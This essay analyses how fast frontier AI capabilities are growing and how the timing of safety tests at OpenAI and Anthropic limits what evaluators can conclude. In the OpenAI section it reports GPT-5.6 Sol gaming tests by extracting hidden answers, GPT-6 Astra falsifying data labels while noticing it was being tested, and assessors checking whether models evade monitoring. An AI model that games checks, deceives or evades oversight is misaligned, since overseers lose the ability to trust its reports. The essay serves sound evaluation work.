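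Suppose a developer treats hacking tasks that take an expert one hour as the warning sign and eight-hour tasks as dangerous. A model's time horizon has to double three times to get from the first to the second. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons on software tasks had doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

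| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Time to go from one hour to eight |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 19 months |
| Software, since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| Software, since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |
| Hacking, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 24 months |
| Hacking, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 14 months |

If the developer tests every six months and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the warning sign, there is about a 6% chance that it will still have missed the sign when the danger arrives 24 months later. With a nine-month gap, the chance is about 38%. Faster progress therefore makes the same tests on the same schedule much less safe. The gap also has to be long enough for the developer to prepare its safeguards after it detects the sign.

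Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even AISI's 4.7-month doubling time implied, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research found a broadly similar trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's estimated doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

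AISI also tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview and found that it was better at hacking than the earlier one. The new checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small, undefended company networks. It solved one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A developer that tested only when it gave a model a new name would have missed this improvement.

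All of these rates are quite uncertain. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days before it revised its set of tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more. Fithian showed that doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, so a gap of three doublings could close in one jump at one point on the scale and last for years at another.

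Naam would expect the danger to arrive later. The length of real tasks that models could do inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. If harmful work is as messy as ordinary office work, developers may have more time than the table suggests. That argument is weaker for hacking, where a model can often check whether an attack worked and try again.

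The tests are also running out at the top of the scale, where Bova and colleagues found the worst results. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks, even with a cap on how much text it could process. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI was building tougher tests, but in December *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range yet. When models pass a test immediately, evaluators can tell that the models are dangerous but not how much more dangerous the next one is.

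Late detection also leaves less time before others have the same ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best model at hacking among those with downloadable weights at the time of AISI's tests, was only four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If a developer took nine months to detect that its model had crossed a threshold, anyone might already be able to download a model about as capable.

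Some thresholds are inherently slow to detect, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Testers need months of data to measure a rate of progress, and by then the rate may have changed. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's investigation of the company as showing that it already had. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. That interval is consistent with both Anthropic's statement and Cotra's interpretation.

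### Forecasting when to test

A developer that could predict a model's scores before training it would not have to test at fixed intervals. Suppose the developer will act at a score of 45%. If it expects the finished model to score 25%, give or take 5 points, it could reasonably wait until the end of the run for a full evaluation. If it expects 43%, it should plan to test partway through and have its safeguards ready before training starts.

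Extending a trend is the easiest way to forecast, but the forecast can soon prove wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about half the predicted 24 hours, more than double the horizon of a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra then considered the forecast much too conservative.

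Developers can also extrapolate from small models to a large one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that this works well for loss, the average error that training reduces, but less well for abilities that appear abruptly. A small model may score zero on a hard test, and that score doesn't help developers predict when a larger model will begin to succeed.

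*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way around this by measuring how accuracy on a benchmark changes with both model size and the amount of help given. For instance, a small model that solves nothing unaided might solve a fifth of the problems with a large hint, and a bigger model might need only a small hint to do as well. The researchers use this pattern to predict how the largest model will score with no help. Their median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard method that uses only unaided scores.

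That is a large improvement for setting a safety buffer. In the bicycle-shop example, the developer acted 18 points below its danger line. An error of 21 points would exceed that margin, while one of 4.3 points would leave most of it. But half of the forecasts had errors above the median, and the largest errors matter most to a developer. Because the method predicts the effect of making a model larger, it may also miss gains from reinforcement learning or better tools.

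Forecasts from partly trained checkpoints could help developers time tests within a training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work showing that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, although some runs differ substantially. A developer could therefore add tests around the stage at which an ability appeared in the previous run, but should keep the regular ones.

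Forecasting would save the most time where testing is slowest. Studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful can take months, and newer models may make the results out of date, as has happened in biology. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using completed studies to estimate how much harmful help increases as particular benchmark scores rise, then applying that relationship to new models. The benchmarks that predict danger in biology could differ from those that predict it in hacking. The idea is sensible, but it needs many studies, since three can't determine the separate effects of five benchmarks. A relationship that held for weaker models also might not hold for a new one that supplies the last skill people lacked to do harm.

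A developer can check how reliable any of these methods is by recording each forecast before training and comparing it with the result. If a model scores well above its forecast, the developer should bring the next evaluation forward and widen its buffer. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a record of accurate forecasts would justify some confidence, but noted in 2024 that none existed and that there might be few generations of models left in which to build one.

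## Time to test before release: OpenAI from GPT-4o to embedded assessors

Even a developer with good forecasts has to fit its last tests between finishing a model and releasing it, and the launch date often determines how long those tests can take. OpenAI's practice is unusually well documented because journalists, outside testers and the company have described it.

### Press reports of short testing times

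In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three anonymous sources. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. GPT-4o was the company's first major opportunity to apply its *Preparedness Framework*, published five months before the launch.

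A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. The team had done dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that OpenAI hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

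The fallback plan was good because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But it depended on someone recognising an alarming result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time for analysis. An unclear result would have been harder to handle. If testers had suspected on the fifth day that broken tools explained a low score, they would have had two days to repair the tools, rerun the tasks and read the transcripts.

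Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its updated framework.

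The comparison with GPT-4 partly reflects a faster release schedule. Between 18 November 2025 and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released at least eight major models and upgrades, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-6.2, about one every 52 days. If each were tested for six months, three or four would be in testing at any time. A small upgrade also needs less testing than a new generation, since much of the earlier evidence still applies. But a few days is very little for a model that might cross a capability threshold, and OpenAI had promised more time.

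### What outside testers could not conclude

Outside testers have made similar complaints under their own names. In 2024, METR found that o1-preview did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model, but it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's view that o3 and o4-mini would probably score higher with more elicitation. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

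| Model | Tester | Time and version | What the tester couldn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | About ten days | An upper limit on its abilities |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Relatively little time | How well they would do with more elicitation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | A reliable time horizon |
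| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days with a near-final version | Whether its good behaviour meant it was well aligned |

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made the model's 50% time horizon hard to estimate. If METR counted these attempts as failures, the horizon was about 11 hours. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

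METR didn't treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on the company's own evidence. With more time, METR could have repaired the tasks and run them again. But testers can't answer its other question, whether future models might learn to evade OpenAI's internal monitoring, without deep access to the company's systems.

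Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. According to its results page, *Scheming research*, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the three-day window, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

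OpenAI has given outsiders better access than these short windows suggest. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) says that biology and cybersecurity testers received GPT-5 both with and without its safety mitigations. Without the mitigations, testers don't have to spend days getting around refusals. Other testers could read the model's raw reasoning.

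The contracts treat results from an unreleased model as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. METR said its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol had not changed as a result of OpenAI's review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. A tester who finds a serious problem a week before launch can therefore tell OpenAI, but may not be free to tell the public.

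### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. Outside testers can then spend a long time on an early version, but they get only a short time with the final version unless the developer delays the release.

The tested and released versions of a model can differ a lot. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested o3-preview in December 2024. The model scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with the limit lifted. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed the public model was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

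Suppose a developer will act if a model reaches 45% on a hacking test, and the model gains 2 percentage points a week late in training. Outsiders test a version from five weeks before release, and it scores 38%. The released model would then score about 48%, which is above the threshold, but the outsiders' report would be accurate only for the earlier, unreleased version.

A developer can partly close this gap by running a quick test on both versions. If the scores match, it can apply the results of the slower tests to the final model. But the quick test has to be large. With 200 separate tasks for each version and scores near 50%, chance could produce a difference of about 10 points either way, which would hide the 10-point gain in the example. With 2,000 tasks each, the margin falls to about 3 points. Using the same tasks for both versions narrows it further. The quick test must also cover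 the dangerous skill.

Upgrades after release raise the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, includes a new assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. For smaller changes, OpenAI has added appendices to an existing card. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and another for "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra.

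An appendix can be enough, but a product can become more dangerous without any new training. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which works on several answers in parallel, because it considered the ordinary model's results strong proxies. With GPT-5.5, it tested the pro setting separately where the extra computation might materially change the risks. The GPT-5.5 policy is better because extra attempts can greatly raise the chance that one succeeds, although the system still has to pick the right answer.

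New tools can matter as much. OpenAI cites GPT-5.5's performance on its simulated networks as an example of how the harness, or scaffolding, can materially change a measured result. A developer should therefore retest after any change that could overturn the conclusion behind its last release, whether or not the model has a new name. A new search tool may need only a quick check if the model was far below a threshold, but could justify a full evaluation if the model was just below it.

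### Which tests fit into a week

Automated question sets can take only hours or days to run. Agent tasks take longer, and METR usually needs at least one or two weeks for them. Mistakes can also take time to find. OpenAI misconfigured a health benchmark for Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after release. A similar mistake in a hacking test could keep a developer from noticing until after launch that a model had crossed a threshold.

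Expert testing can be quick if the developer books people in advance. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answered any request, and to judge how much it would help a novice. A review of methods takes longer. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst an attacker could do with them, and outsiders spent several weeks reviewing that process before the models were released. OpenAI changed the final process in response to their feedback, which would have been difficult to do in a week.

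Trials with human participants can take months, because organisers have to recruit people and laboratory work has to wait for cells to grow. A developer that wants trial results before a launch must therefore start with an earlier version of the model and check later whether the results still apply to the version it releases.

Automation speeds up some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards on many subjects. The search used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, which would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips or about three days on 10,000. However, it tested the model's safeguards rather than its underlying abilities.

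Faster computers shorten testing less when people do most of the work. Suppose each round of agent tests needs 4 days of computing and 6 days of people reading transcripts and making repairs, and testers need three rounds to get the model's best performance. The evaluation takes 30 days, and computers ten times as fast would cut it only to about 19. AI models that read the transcripts could save more time, provided they detect what people would.

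### The case for a fixed minimum

If a law or the company fixed a minimum testing period, its length would no longer be up for debate when the company chose a launch date. OpenAI employees complained that GPT-4o got only one week of testing, but it launched on schedule. Outside teams could also reserve staff if they knew how long they would have. Across the industry, their access has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days.

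Longer testing delays releases, and if OpenAI waited alone, it might lose customers to rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI. A shared rule would weaken this objection among the companies it covered. It also wouldn't have to reduce the number of releases. Under a four-week minimum, a company could still release a model every 52 days if it worked on the next one while testers examined the current one, but each model would reach the public up to four weeks later.

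Those weeks can matter for safety too. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders an opportunity that may narrow as models improve. If that is right, holding the model back also delays those fixes. The argument is much weaker for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because defences such as vaccines take far longer to prepare than software patches.

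A more basic objection is that days are a poor measure of testing effort. Five days with a version that never refuses could reveal more than twenty with one that refuses constantly. A sensible minimum period would therefore start only when testers have suitable access to a working, near-final version. It could be shorter for an upgrade that barely changes the scores on a large, quick test, and it should extend automatically if a result is unclear.

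A staged release can provide some of this time. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, that it would start with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. METR published its findings the same day, which gave outsiders 13 days to react before general release. The gap helps only if the company is willing to delay the wider release, and it doesn't cover risks from the developer's own use of a model, which begin earlier.

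### Assessors inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. METR had already tried an alternative for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically, regardless of the companies' release dates.

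In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes their assignments in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
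- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints and records from the run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

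The two published schedules for embedded assessments are much longer than three days. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. At the recent pace, OpenAI would release about two major models or upgrades in that time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week assessment starting in early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

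OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, and it can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

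In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes, the lists of pre-approved employees and the lack of access to internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The critics are right that the program falls short of the promise, but the assessors will still see much more than testers usually do.

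Publication may also lag behind a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before the assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. If the finding is that a model is unsafe to release, the delay would help only if OpenAI also held the model back, which Transluce's published terms don't require. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would make it harder to keep a finding private through several releases.

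The pilots let outsiders do part of their work earlier, during training and internal use. METR can compare checkpoints, and Transluce can examine a model the public may not see for months. But the pilots focus on alignment and safeguards, so an outside team testing whether the next model can help build a weapon or break into a power grid still depends on the time OpenAI allows before release.

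## Thresholds neither crossed nor ruled out: Anthropic's biology and AI research tests

Even with more time, testers can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. For much of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic could neither establish that its best models had crossed certain capability thresholds, including one for biological weapons and one for AI research, nor confidently rule it out. In biology, the company strengthened its safeguards while the question was still open. In AI research, it kept judging its models to be below the threshold, with growing doubt, and then replaced the threshold.

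### Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards of May 2025

A model reaches Anthropic's first biological threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it. To keep a model on ASL-2, the company's baseline safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic had made that case for its earlier models but couldn't make it for Claude Opus 4. In one test, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold gain would mean significant additional risk and that a gain of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable.

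The result was just within the acceptable range. If the internet-only group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the gain would have been almost 2.9 times, and chance can easily move the average of a small group by three points. No model could have reached the fivefold upper limit in this trial, because with the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have been a fourfold gain. A limit on the absolute score would have avoided this problem.

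Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The main new protection was classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. The company also controls who gets exemptions from the classifiers, pays people who report ways around them, and guards the model's weights more closely.

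Anthropic was right to apply the safeguards without waiting for proof that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous. Many people could have died if the model was dangerous and the company had waited, whereas acting early risked only the expense of some unnecessary filtering. Anthropic later wrote that the safeguards had proved feasible and had put a reasonable burden on its operations.

Anthropic had also just made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, not only those working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of users getting around the filters, which is more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but changing the requirement in the month it first applied raises the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't have met the old one.

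A threshold also does little good unless someone checks that the safeguards it triggers are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers had a gap from May 2025 until April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had made the right decision about its model's abilities, but for eleven months it did not notice that it had only partly implemented that decision.

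### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high.

An invented example shows why a test can stop being useful both for detecting danger and for ruling it out. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes a certain test. If only a fifth of harmless models also pass, then a pass raises the probability of danger from 20% to 56%, and a fail rules it out. Suppose that a few years later, 95% of harmless models pass. A pass then raises the probability from 20% to only 21%. A fail would still rule out danger, but hardly any model fails.

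The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work. This was probably the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites. In the summer of 2025, its organisers randomly assigned novices to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

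The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. In a pooled analysis, the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly lowered the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

The trial was also too small to show much about whether the models helped people complete the whole sequence. About four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed it. If the models had raised the completion rate from 5% to 10%, about four more people would have succeeded, and chance alone could produce or hide a difference of that size. To measure the effect reliably, organisers would need either easier tasks or several times as many participants.

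Anthropic's main complaint was that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. It had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by mid-February 2026. A trial showing that older models gave no help would not have shown the same for the newer ones, whereas a finding that they gave a lot of help would more likely have still applied, since later models are rarely worse. Slow studies are therefore better at confirming danger than at ruling it out, which gives a developer one more reason to add safeguards before the results arrive.

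Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would also help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that this had mostly not happened, partly because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to change course. A company can protect its own product while it is still unsure, but a government will probably want clear evidence of danger before it restricts a whole industry.

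The next biological threshold will be even harder to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines it in terms of weapons that could cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model in place of a world-class specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The policy compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

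The wording clearly specifies who the attackers are and what they lack, but the threshold is hard to test. Although testers can recruit hundreds of novices, they can't recruit enough well-funded expert teams for a randomised trial. They will have to rely mostly on specialists to judge the model's work, and those specialists may disagree about which part of their expertise is hard.

### When a model could replace a junior researcher

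Anthropic originally worried that an autonomous AI model might copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company made that ability a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research. An AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, possibly faster than anyone could test for it.

In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold in two. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing bad goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

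The lower threshold is less concrete than it sounds because a job is more than a collection of tasks. A junior researcher also notices when an experiment is pointless, remembers what the team tried last month and asks for help at the right time. A model could do most of a researcher's assignments better than the researcher and still need someone to supervise it. Whether that counts as fully automating the work depends on how much supervision the tester allows.

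On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", as it had noted for Claude Opus 4.5. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 that day.

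This was a partial version of the precaution Anthropic had taken in biology, where it treated a model it was unsure about as if it needed the next level of safeguards. This time, it decided that the model was below the threshold but still did some of the work that crossing it would have required. The sabotage report was useful because it examined the danger directly and didn't depend on the answer to an unclear question about junior staff. But two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold.

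### Risk reports instead of a testing schedule

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also ended the fixed schedule of comprehensive assessments. Anthropic now has to publish its analysis at certain times. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one. It has these timing rules:

| What happens | What Anthropic publishes | When |
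|---|---|---|
| Three to six months pass since the last risk report | A risk report on all its public models and on any internal ones with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | At the end of that period, covering the situation up to 30 days earlier |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model | With the release |
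| It determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | An analysis of that model | Within 30 days of the determination |

A risk report brings together test results, safeguards and ways that harm could occur, and gives an overall judgement of how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic still publishes a system card for each new model, but it doesn't have to publish a risk report with every release. The company wants these reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months.

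The policy gives internal models more attention than before. At a minimum, a risk report must include any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Rules based only on release would not cover such a model until it was released.

But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one. Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March, begin to suspect in May that it is unusually risky, and Anthropic determines on 1 June that it is. An analysis published on 1 July would be on time, though staff would have been using the model for four months.

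The regular reports don't fully solve this. If Anthropic published a report on 31 January covering the situation on 1 January, and the next one on 31 July, a model that entered internal use on 2 January might first appear almost seven months later. An extra analysis would come sooner only if Anthropic judged the model's risks to be significantly greater than those of models it had already analysed in public. Small improvements since the last public analysis can therefore add up and trigger a new one. However, a short analysis in a system card also counts, so if a developer publishes one with every release, each new model is compared with the most recent release.

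Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 for similar reasons, and its experience in biology supports that decision, because a company bound to the quick tests of 2023 would have learned little from them by 2026.

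A developer can adapt an argument to new evidence more easily than a fixed threshold, but it can also more easily adapt the argument to the conclusion it wants. Anthropic acknowledges that two developers could have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, it could choose which evidence will count shortly before each report, rather than years ahead. For example, it could announce in January that in July's report it will treat the research threshold as crossed if three of five named indicators have doubled. It could choose new indicators for the following report, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

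Outside review of the first risk report showed what can go wrong without such limits. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

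METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It eventually agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports of automated research suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. Reviewers can help by checking a company's evidence as well as its conclusion. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed that Anthropic had not yet shown it to be right, and a similar argument about a stronger model might have led to a serious mistake.

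### From nine to eighty-one

The threshold for AI research has changed several times since Anthropic split it.

| Policy version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
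| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to AI's overall abilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A doubling that also seems likely to lead to still faster progress |

The current version keeps a second criterion, under which models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Most of the debate is about the doubling criterion.

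Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, and those gains multiply. In the policy's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a company would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one.

The example also shows why doubling researchers' output isn't enough to double the overall pace of progress. Suppose AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms while the supply of chips grows as before. In a year, algorithms improve ninefold and computation grows threefold, for a combined gain of 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the old pace. To reach 81-fold with the same chips, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which means progressing three times as fast as before.

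To declare the threshold crossed, Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of progress twice as high as each of two baselines. The first is the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The second is the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much AI help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computation, caused a substantial part of the doubling.

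In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI doubles it again. The overall pace stays the same, so Anthropic wouldn't treat the threshold as crossed, even though research is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI leads to ever faster improvement, but it concedes that this has been difficult to put into a usable definition.

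The revision fits that purpose, since a steady pace gives others as much time to prepare as they had before. But it also conceals the danger that the pace of progress could double almost immediately if the chip shortage ended, when the company would already depend on AI for much of its research. A lower threshold based only on AI's contribution would give warning of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI performs, which could supply the figure for such a threshold.

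### 1.97 in August, crossed in November

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models and activities up to 15 July. Its most capable models included Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The company rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, says the company was noticeably less sure of this rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) says that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its case on misalignment.

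Because the tests were saturated, the question depended on estimates of the pace of progress. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

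On the policy's scale, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, and a factor of 2 means an 81-fold gain. No existing measurement of AI progress can reliably distinguish the two. The wording "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the central estimate, but it described the company as below its threshold when it could have described the company as roughly at it.

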